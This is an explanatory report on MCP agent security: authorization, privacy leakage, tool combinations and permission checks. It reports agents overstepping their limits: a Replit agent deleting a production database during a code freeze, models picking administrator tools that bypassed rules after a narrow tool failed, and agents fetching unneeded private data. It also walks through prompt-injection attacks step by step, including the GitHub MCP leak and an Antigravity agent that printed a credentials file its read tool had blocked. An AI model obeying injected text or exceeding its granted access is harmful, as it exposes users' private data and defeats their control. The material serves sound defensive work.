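This protection depends on the authorization server. The host must name the intended MCP server whenever it requests a token, but some authorization servers don't support tying the token to that server. If a token has no audience, the MCP server needs another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

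### How an old consent can serve an attacker

A server like Tallyline, which connects many hosts to one outside service, can become a confused deputy if it mishandles consent. Tallyline uses one fixed client ID with the accounting service for requests from every host. After Ana approves Tallyline once, the accounting service leaves a cookie in her browser and skips the consent page the next time.

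Tallyline lets any program register automatically, so an attacker registers one and gives the attacker's own website as the return address. The attacker then sends Ana a link that starts a login for this program. When she clicks it, Tallyline forwards her browser to the accounting service, which finds the cookie and approves the request without asking her anything. Tallyline sends a code for the attacker's program to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a Tallyline token and can use Ana's accounts through Tallyline.

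Ana had allowed Tallyline to use her accounts for her own assistant, but Tallyline used that approval for a stranger's program. Similarly, Hardy's compiler used a licence meant for one file to overwrite another. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and so knows the secret.

The attack needs four conditions:

- Tallyline uses one fixed client ID with the accounting service.
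- Tallyline lets new programs register automatically.
- The accounting service remembers earlier consent.
- Tallyline doesn't ask for consent to each new program.

Tallyline can't control the accounting service's cookies, but it can ask for consent itself. MCP requires Tallyline to keep a list of the programs each user has approved and to check it before forwarding a user to the accounting service. For a new program, Tallyline must show a page with the program's name, the access it is requesting at the accounting service and the address where the code will be sent. Ana would then see that an unfamiliar program was requesting access to her accounts, even though the accounting service would not have asked for her consent.

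Tallyline must compare the return address with the registered one character by character. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the absence of this check among the common examples of the weakness. The approval page must not load inside another website, where an attacker could disguise the approve button. Tallyline must also wait until Ana approves before it sets the cookie that marks the login as approved, or the attacker could skip the page.

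Per-client consent still relies on Ana to notice something odd, and an attacker can register a program under the name of a well-known assistant. The return address is better evidence of a program's identity than its name. But desktop assistants often use `localhost`, the user's own machine, and a malicious program on that machine can use the same address. Using web addresses as client IDs makes names harder to fake but doesn't prevent this.

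### Why a state handle proves nothing about the caller

Suppose Tallyline has a tool that prepares a yearly report and returns the handle `rpt_4821`, which the model includes in later calls. If Tallyline assumes that anyone with a report's handle owns the report, another customer who tries `rpt_4822` may get a stranger's accounts.

A long random handle is hard to guess, but it can leak from the model's context, like the basket identifier. The host adds an access token to the request header, so the token stays out of the context.

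MCP therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing the report under the user's name and the handle together, such as `ana:rpt_4821`, and taking the name from the verified token. If a customer called Ben presents Ana's handle, Tallyline looks for `ben:rpt_4821` and finds nothing. The server can't take the name from an argument, because Ben could then enter "ana".

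This check is especially important when Tallyline uses a shared service account. The accounting service receives requests for Ana and Ben from the same account, so it can't stop Tallyline from giving one customer's report to the other.

### From no rules to the July 2026 version

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine and gained its authorization rules in stages. Zhou and colleagues trace the versions up to November 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what the July revision added.

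| Version | Authorization rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 and PKCE; automatic registration of hosts recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers say which authorization server they use; hosts request tokens for a named server; servers check the audience |
| November 2025 | Client IDs that are web addresses preferred to automatic registration |
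| July 2026 | Automatic registration deprecated; hosts check the issuer's name when the response includes it; hosts may not reuse client credentials with a different authorization server |

In the March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the worked example had the MCP server act as its own authorization server, although a separate one was allowed. Separating the two roles lets a tool developer use a specialist's login system instead of writing one, and the June version made this separation easier. Even so, the maintainers wrote in their announcement of the July release that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

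Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the November 2025 text, makes authorization optional, as do the June 2025 and July 2026 versions. This is reasonable for a public weather server, which doesn't need to identify its callers, but it means a server can follow the protocol and still let anyone on the internet call its tools. The rules above cover only remote connections. Local servers that use stdio should take their credentials from the environment instead.

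### What servers do in practice

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey of open-source MCP servers by the security vendor Astrix, reports that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% use static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

These figures are rough. Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read their README files, not their code. About 30% weren't real servers, so the results describe roughly 3,600. The 88% combines the 53%, the 8.5% and another 26.4% of servers whose credential type the model couldn't identify. That last group makes up nearly a third of the servers counted as needing credentials, and Skverer concedes that some of them may only mention credentials in passing.

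Astrix sells products for managing machine credentials, and it published the survey alongside a free tool that fetches a server's key from a vault when the server starts. The tool keeps the key out of configuration files, but as Skverer says, it doesn't reduce what the key can access or make it expire.

Zhou and colleagues tested live MCP servers. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an opening MCP message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used static keys or tokens.

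Astrix counted published code, much of it for local use, while Zhou and colleagues counted servers reachable over the internet, where OAuth matters most. The higher OAuth share therefore doesn't show that adoption tripled in a year. The 40.55% also sounds worse than it is, because most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

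They then examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any return address from an anonymous registrant | 114 | An attacker can have codes sent to their own website |
| Accepts logins without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | A thief can redeem an intercepted code |
| Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 | The user can't see where the code will go |
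| Doesn't properly check the return address during login | 28 | An attacker may be able to divert the code |
| Accepts the same code twice | 6 | A thief can reuse a code that the host has already redeemed |

Flaws are worse in combination. On one document-management server, an attacker could substitute their own return address and leave out PKCE. If the attacker persuaded a user to click a link and log in, the code went to the attacker, who could redeem it and take over the user's access. The researchers tested with their own accounts and stopped before accessing anyone's real data. Their reports led to nine CVE entries.

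The 119 servers aren't a random sample of the 2,428 that used OAuth, because all of them supported automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs, and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls. Even when registration is open, an attacker can take over an account only if the victim clicks a link and, usually, approves the request. The study is good evidence that these mistakes are common where automatic registration is available, and it supports the decision to deprecate that feature, but it can't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

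The NSA's guidance, published in May 2026, makes similar criticisms. It finds that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with a login often don't distinguish between users who may read records and users who may change or delete them. It also warns that an approved server can gain new capabilities or access to more data without the user being asked again.

The NSA also objects that MCP doesn't require tokens to expire or be replaced. Its guidance predates the July version of MCP, which recommends short-lived access tokens and requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for hosts that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop applications. The objection is therefore too broad for the current version, though that version still allows long-lived access tokens.

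The NSA advises organisations to prefer a local server for private data. This is good advice if the organisation has reviewed the server's code, but an unfamiliar server would need a sandbox first.

### What the operator learns from a call

Even over a secure connection, the tool's operator receives the arguments, which often contain more than the tool needs. For example, a user asks what the weather will be near her oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The weather service needs only the city and the date, but the model sends it the hospital's full name and address, from which the operator can guess that the user has cancer.

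In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested how often this happens. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal details and gave them to three models, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with instructions to share as little as possible. The table shows how many of the resulting tool calls contained at least one private detail that the tool didn't need.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With privacy instructions |
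|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may disclose less. The requests were also designed to contain private details, so disclosure rates would be lower in ordinary use. Still, when asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks.

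An operator can learn more by combining calls. A month of searches, appointments and routes can reveal far more about a person's life than a single search for a bankruptcy lawyer. Logging in makes this easier, because the token ties every call to the same account. OAuth can keep strangers out of Ana's data, but it also identifies her to Tallyline. Following the NSA's advice to log the exact parameters of every call also creates another store of private data that someone has to protect.

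### Removing details before the call leaves

ToolMinimize is a program that runs between the agent and the tool and rewrites a call's arguments before the host sends them. It looks for private details using text patterns and a list of sensitive places, then decides which of them the tool needs from the tool's schema and rules for common kinds of tool. It can delete an optional field, make a value less precise, substitute a placeholder or shorten a number such as a postcode. Other systems block calls that contain private data, so a user whose weather request included such data would get no forecast.

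Li and Xu score the exposure in each call with a formula:

privacy cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

The sum covers every private detail the program finds. Sensitivity ranges from 1 for vague hints to 4 for health, money or direct identifiers. Exposure depends on who runs the tool and ranges from 0.2 for a program on the user's device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. Despite its name, the necessity term is 1 when the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 when it does.

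In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize replaces all three with "New York, NY". The score falls to 0 because the service needs the city, but the operator still learns which city the user asked about.

On 307 calls written by the three models, the program cut the average privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. The reduction was 79.0% on 25 public MCP servers' tool definitions that did not mark which details the tools needed. The median delay was under 2 milliseconds, negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a call.

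The reported reductions cover only the details the program detects, and anything it misses goes to the operator unchanged. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%. The true reduction is therefore smaller than reported, possibly much smaller for some kinds of data.

Li and Xu also report that every rewritten call in the live test remained valid, but "valid" here means only that the call fitted the schema and kept the fields marked as necessary. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the program had removed an address the tool needed. A person who wants directions to a clinic has to tell the map service where the clinic is, so rewriting can't completely hide the destination.

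An optional step uses GPT-4o to check whether each private detail is essential to the task. It removes details that the basic version leaves in places such as the body of an email, and raises the reductions to between 85.1% and 95.6%. It also adds about 0.8 seconds per call and, if the agent runs on another company's model, sends the details to OpenAI as well.

ToolMinimize assumes an operator who follows the protocol but may keep or sell the data received. A malicious tool author could also exploit the schema. When the program has no special rule for a tool, it relies on the schema, which the author writes, to decide what data is necessary. Marking a field as required makes the program more likely to leave its contents unchanged. The program flags a schema that marks every field as required, but an author who wanted only Ana's client list could mark that one field and avoid the warning.

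## How authority grows when an agent holds several tools

Ana can read a tool's code, confine it to one folder and give it a token with limited permissions, and still miss what it makes possible when combined with other tools. Suppose her assistant has three tools. A mail reader opens messages in her inbox. A file store returns the studio's private documents, including the payroll. A web request tool fetches any address the model writes. None of them can send an email, change a file or run a program.

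A stranger sends Ana an email telling her assistant to confirm the payroll at a web address. Ana then asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it opens the payroll file and requests the stranger's address with the salaries written into it. The stranger's server logs every address it receives, so the stranger can read the salaries in the log.

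Each tool worked as its definition describes. The file store has no internet connection and the web tool can't open files, but the assistant used the result of one call, held in its context, as the argument of the next. It therefore has more authority than its tools' separate permissions suggest. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that many dangerous authorities are combinations, which nobody will find by checking operations one at a time.

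### Three tools, alone and together

The table shows what a stranger could cause if the model followed hostile text. It assumes that only Ana and her staff write the files in the store and the host shows Ana the model's answers as plain text.

| Tools the agent holds | What hostile text could cause | What could reach the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | A false summary of the inbox | Nothing |
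| File store | Nothing, since no stranger's text gets in | Nothing |
| Web request | A false answer, or a request to the stranger's site | Whatever Ana has typed in the conversation |
| Mail reader and file store | The agent opens files Ana didn't ask about | Nothing |
| Mail reader and web request | An email leads the agent to pass on other emails | Private messages, including password-reset links |
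| File store and web request | A web page leads the agent to pass on a file | Private files |
| All three | One email leads the agent to any message or file | Private messages and files |

Two of the three pairs are enough for theft, because some tools serve two roles. An inbox holds both Ana's private messages and text from anyone who has her address. A web request tool can bring in strangers' text and send data out. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Checking every combination by hand also soon becomes impractical, since 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

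Disconnecting a tool halfway through a task doesn't undo what the tool has already done. If the model has read the payroll, the salaries stay in its context after the host removes the file store, and the model can still send them out through a web tool that Ana adds later. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose recording every kind of access the agent has held during a session and keeping that record until the host discards the context.

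### The lethal trifecta

A quicker check is to look at the kinds of access the tools give in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison advises against giving an agent all three at once. Companies can fix their own products when someone reports such an attack, but they can't do much for users who combine tools themselves, which MCP encourages.

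The route by which data can leave is easy to overlook. Willison counts anything that makes a web request as such a route, including an image that loads by itself or a link the user clicks. In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images stored on other websites, so opening one could send a request to an attacker's server with stolen data in the image's address. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects this case and many like it.

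An agent can leak data just by choosing which links to open. Claude's web-fetching tool would open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul described a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site had instructions for the agent to find its user's profile by following the links that spelled the user's name, so the order of its visits revealed the name. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

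Untrusted content can also appear in a company's own records. In an attack called ForcedLeak, hostile text arrived through a public web form that fed a company's Salesforce customer records. When an employee asked the Salesforce agent to process the new record, the agent treated the text as trustworthy and sent out sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*.

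Willison considers the outbound route the easiest of the three to cut without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests. Hostile text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer in that mode. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and concedes that it reduces functionality somewhat.

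### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent working on its own should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise. Meta works through the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox:

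| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new |
| Sensitive access | It runs in a test environment without real mail | Nearly all practical use |
| Change and communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

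The rule covers harm that the trifecta leaves out. If an email leads Ana's assistant to delete her invoices, no data leaves the studio, but the assistant has still combined a stranger's text with access to her files and the ability to change them. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because he had found that the trifecta addresses only data theft.

Willison later objected to one of the pairs of properties that Meta's diagram marks as safe: untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things. For example, an agent that reads a public forum and posts replies under a company's name could be led to post scam links, even if it holds no private data. Meta could answer that the company's account is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties, but then the agent's classification depends on how broadly a developer interprets "sensitive".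 The rule makes more sense as a guard against the worst outcomes, which is how Meta words it, than as proof that an agent is safe.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Help Net Security recalls that a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database of more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. An agent that reads only its owner's text can pass both tests and still do this. Meta says the rule doesn't address mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

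A more practical objection is that the most useful agents need all three properties. Ana wants an assistant that reads an enquiry from a new client, looks up her prices and past work, and replies. Meta recommends supervision, though it admits that this suits agents that run in the background badly. People also approve most of what they see. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Approval therefore seldom stopped anything, though this doesn't prove that users were careless, because many of the requests were probably fine.

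Splitting the work into stages can help. Meta suggests that an agent could research a question on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order matters because an agent that opened the private files first would go online with their contents already in its context.

The newest objection is that models now resist these attacks well enough to make the tests unnecessary. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee suggested that the article could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could catch one trick, in which a software package includes instructions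 for the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing. As with the perfect browser score, zero failures in 72 scenarios doesn't rule out failures in others. Resistant models make successful attacks rarer, but how much a successful attack can reach still depends on the agent's combination of tools.

### A public bug report that exposed private projects

A single server can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), researchers at Invariant Labs set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server.

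The researchers filed an issue on the public repository with instructions to publish information about the repository's owner. They then played the owner and asked Claude to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on the public repository. Anyone could read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

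The server's author hadn't hidden anything in it, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in its code. GitHub received a valid token with each request, but a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions someone has authorised, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes.

Parkinson and colleagues work out how much more authority the agent had than it needed. When a user logs in with GitHub's older type of token and its broad `repo` scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's issues takes two read-only tools on that repository. A token with only that access would have prevented the theft, but the agent couldn't have used it to fix code if the user asked for that next, which is why people tend to issue the broad token.

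Invariant Labs recommends a rule that allows only one repository per session. Its software blocks any call to a repository other than the one used earlier in the session. This stops the attack without relying on the model to recognise it. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, and it doesn't help if the agent can leak the data through a different server, such as one for email.

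Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". The demonstration doesn't include a success rate, but it shows that trustworthy tools can together make theft possible.

### The Git server and the file server

In a second case, ordinary bugs became more serious when an agent also held other tools. Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files, and other developers use that server as a model. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes three flaws in the server that became widely known in January 2026.

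| Flaw | What went wrong | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server never compared the path in a call with the repository set in its configuration | Access to any repository on the machine |
| CVE-2025-68143 | The `git_init` tool accepted any folder | Turning a folder of private keys into a repository, then reading the keys into the context |
| CVE-2025-68144 | The `git_diff` tool passed an argument to Git without checking it | Overwriting a file, usually with nothing |

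An attacker could exploit these flaws through hostile text in a project's documentation or a web page. According to *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, `git_init` worked on any folder the server process could reach. A sandbox would therefore have limited the damage.

By itself, the Git server could read and destroy files, but Cyata found no way to make it run an attacker's program. The researchers found one after adding Anthropic's Filesystem server, which can write files. A repository's settings file can name a command for Git to run whenever someone stages a file (marks it for inclusion in the next version). The attack needed both servers, because only the Filesystem server could write those settings and only the Git server could stage a file. An agent with both could run any command on the user's machine, although neither server offered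 a tool for running commands.

Cyata points out that many coding applications have their own file-writing tool, which could have served in place of the Filesystem server. The people most likely to install a Git server therefore often had this combination.

Anthropic didn't at first accept Cyata's June 2025 report. It reopened the report in July, after Cyata showed that it could run code, and completed the fixes by December. Anthropic also removed `git_init`. The Hacker News (2026) gives 2025.12.18 as the version that fixed the path check, and Cyata advises everyone to use that version or a later one.

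Unlike the GitHub demonstration, this case had a software fix. But Git still runs commands from a repository's settings by design, so a tool that can edit those settings remains dangerous when the agent also has a tool that operates Git. Techzine sensibly concludes that organisations should assess an agent's permissions together instead of tool by tool.

### How common the combinations are

In a May 2026 white paper, the security vendor Noma Security sorted hundreds of popular MCP servers, along with written instruction files called Skills, by eight kinds of risky capability. Help Net Security reports that half of the servers able to communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data, which gave them the lethal trifecta without any other tool. According to the article's headline, one server in four could open an agent to code execution. Noma also found well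 over a hundred high-risk tools in a typical company's environment.

These figures come from a vendor and measure what tools could do, not successful attacks. The most common risk Noma found was the ability to change data, which is also what people want many tools for. The "half" applies only to servers that can communicate externally. The finding is still useful because a user who installs one such server may not think of it as a combination.

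### Agents that pick a broader tool than they need

An agent's spare authority would matter less if the agent used only what each task required. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this when nobody is attacking them. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three tools had narrow access, and the other three went further than necessary, for example by using administrator rights, skipping a safety check or exposing extra data. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that the narrow tools were sufficient.

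Each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the agent's first call and worked on the second. The broad tools worked on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever the agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a broad tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had. In one example, a user asked a smaller Qwen model to enrol a student in a course. When the enrolment service was briefly unavailable, the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed every enrolment rule.

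These rates overstate what would happen on a normal working day, when most calls succeed. GPT-5.2's five immediate choices, under 1% of tasks, are a better guide to its behaviour when nothing goes wrong. The scoring is also strict, since a person might well try something stronger after two different tools had failed. Services do fail, though, and the author of a malicious tool can return an error on purpose. The study didn't test deliberate errors, but its results suggest that a few could push some agents towards broader tools.

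Yang and colleagues also prompted three small Qwen models to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced the failures, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Training on similar tasks worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 27.0%.

General safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without teaching it to choose tools no broader than a harmless task needs. One such method cut a Qwen2.5 model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

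### Agents that retrieve more than the request needs

An agent can also exceed its task by calling unnecessary tools. Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured this with private data in *OVERACT* (2026). A user who asks a banking assistant for a current balance needs one call, but the agent may also fetch recent transactions, savings and card details. The researchers wrote 240 tasks in eight fields, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each field. They wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each task, making 720 test requests. Two people marked the smallest set of tools that each request's wording required.

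All seven models called more tools than necessary, averaging from 1.18 tools called for each one needed (DeepSeek-v3) to 2.39 (DeepSeek-v4-Pro). DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, but it also missed more of the necessary tools than any other model. The models made almost no excess calls when requests were precise, but made 2.7 times the necessary number when requests were vague. The excess grew as the number of available tools rose to 24, then levelled off.

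Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of costs. Let *θ* be the probability that a request needs a certain tool, *c*⁻ the cost of leaving out a necessary tool and *c*⁺ the cost of an unnecessary call. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − *θ*)*c*⁺, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *θc*⁻. Calling it is therefore the cheaper choice when

*θ* > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁺ + *c*⁻)

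If leaving out a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, many tools meet that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models actually calculate this. It fits their finding that making a model's output less random had almost no effect on excess calls.

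They also tried five changes to the prompt. Without any of them, the models averaged about 1.7 calls for each one needed.

| Change to the prompt | Tools called per tool needed | Necessary tools called |
|---|---|---|
| List exactly the tools the task needs | 0.96 | 95% |
| Have the agent ask for clarification | 1.09 | 74% |
| Two prompts asking for a narrow scope or minimal data | 1.18 and 1.42 | 86% and 89% |
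| Have the agent restate the user's intent first | 1.74 | 96% |

Asking for restraint helped, but the agents also left out more of what they needed. Clarification may work better in real use than in the test, which gave no credit for good questions. The exact list worked best, but someone has to know in advance which tools are needed. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added, so an approximate list offers little protection.

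In a separate experiment with moderate and vague requests, making agents justify each planned call slightly increased the excess, because the agents treated a plausible reason as permission. Making them justify each call and then remove the unjustified ones cut the private data they retrieved unnecessarily by 43%, though the share of necessary tools they called fell from 94% to 89%.

The scoring is based on the literal request, so some of the calls it counts as excess are helpful. People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. When the request was precise, they considered 93.3% unwanted. Even a harmless extra read adds private data to the context, where a later tool can send it out.

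Evaluators in 2026 also recorded agents acting outside their assigned scope when the network allowed it.

### Handing work to other agents

An agent can give part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context and set of tools. This can narrow authority. Ana's assistant could start a helper that has only the web tool, ask it when a supplier opens, and accept only a time in reply. A hostile web page might make the helper report the wrong time, but the helper has no private files to leak, and a time can't carry an instruction back to the assistant.

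Most of that protection disappears if the helper replies in ordinary sentences. It could repeat the hostile page's instruction, and the main assistant, which can open the payroll, would then read it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore treats any channel between two agents as two-way, even if one agent appears only to give orders and the other only to follow them. Parisel's method counts the actions of every agent that a given agent could influence as part of that agent's own reach. This produces a deliberately cautious map for finding risky arrangements, and a path on it doesn't show that an attack would work.

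Delegation widens authority when a sub-agent has access that the main agent lacks. Willison describes an attack that demonstrates this, which the security company PromptArmor carried out in November 2025 on Antigravity, Google's coding application. A poisoned web page told the main agent to collect code and cloud credentials from the user's project. The agent's file-reading tools blocked access to the credentials file, so the agent printed the file with its command tool. It then had a browser sub-agent visit a web address that contained the stolen data. Antigravity restricted the browser to a list of allowed sites, but the default list included a service where anyone can create an address and record the requests it receives.

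An agent may also be able to grant access that it doesn't have itself. Parisel describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's request to read it. A review of the first agent's own permissions would show nothing alarming, yet anyone who could mislead it could get it to approve someone else's access to the data.

Starting a sub-agent also creates a fresh context, which could let an agent get around the Rule of Two. An assistant that had read both a hostile email and the payroll could start a sub-agent with web access and include the salaries in its instructions. Parkinson and colleagues propose that sub-agents inherit the record of everything their parent session has held, so this one would count as having already seen private data and untrusted text. They haven't tested this design, and they acknowledge that it can't track data once an agent passes it to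 an unrelated party.

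## Deciding whether a call may run

Even a well-chosen set of tools includes some that can do harm when misused. The last chance to stop a harmful call is after the model writes it and before the host runs it. Because the call is structured data, ordinary software can check it against a rule and get the same result every time.

### Where the check sits and what it can use

The host can make this check itself, or a company can put a gateway between its hosts and their tools so that one set of rules covers every agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy checker that developers can build into an agent, or that users can set up as a gateway for an existing agent's traffic without changing the agent's code. The gateway version cannot check tools built into the agent, because those calls never pass through it. Neither version limits what a local server's own code can do.

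| What the check looks at | What it can establish | A bad call that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Whether the agent may use it at all | A payment to the wrong account |
| The arguments | Whether the values fall within set limits | A second payment of a bill that Ana has already paid |
| The user's task | Whether the task calls for this action | A payment of a fake invoice, after Ana said "pay the bills" |
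| The origin of the data | Whether a value came from a source the user chose | A payment to an account that an attacker wrote into that source |

Surapani and colleagues want the check to use both of their maps together to determine what the agent may do and whether the text that led to the call is allowed to trigger it.

### How often people approve

Many hosts leave the decision to the user. Claude Code, for example, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the source of the figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

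To test whether people notice unsafe requests, Anthropic commissioned a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured, and the command did not run even if they approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

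The testers were hired to work on an artificial project, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own databases. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The low stakes are less likely to explain the drop over a session, because testers who saw the command late had at least as much at stake as those who saw it early.

### Allow lists

An allow list saves the user from answering the same permission prompt repeatedly. It works well when its rules are narrow, such as a rule permitting a particular code formatter. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Most of the people who wrote rules had therefore given up the protection prompts were meant to provide.

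Deny rules suit actions that no task should need. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code applies deny rules, and rules that always prompt the user, before the automatic check. So a company can use deny rules to forbid an action even if a model would have approved it.

### Why a "read-only" label can't replace the prompt

MCP lets a tool's author add annotations, including one that marks the tool as read-only. A host might reasonably skip the approval prompt for such a tool if the company wrote the server itself. But if nobody has examined the server, the annotation is only the author's claim about the code. An author who wanted to delete files without a prompt could mark the deleting tool as read-only. MCP therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

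Even an accurate label leaves a risk, because a misled model could put Ana's bank details in a search query.

Labels are more useful when someone other than the tool's author assigns them. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps two lists of tools. The agent reads one, which may contain descriptions written by the tools' authors. The software that grants permissions uses the other, which contains effects and sensitive arguments that the host has reviewed. Iyer and Babu had two people label the tools in their test by risk and used the higher label when they disagreed. A host can apply the same caution to an unfamiliar tool by assuming that every call may change or send something until a reviewer finds otherwise.

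### Approval by a classifier

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. A call in Claude Code goes through these checks:

1. Deny rules block it, and "ask" rules send it to the user.
2. Tools on a fixed list that cannot change anything run at once, as do calls that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code.
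3. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
4. A language model acting as a classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The third step, like a sandbox limited to the project folder, does not stop another program from running an edited file before the user reviews it.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the call, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reasons through the same evidence before making a final decision. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the host asks the user, or stops the agent if nobody is there to ask.

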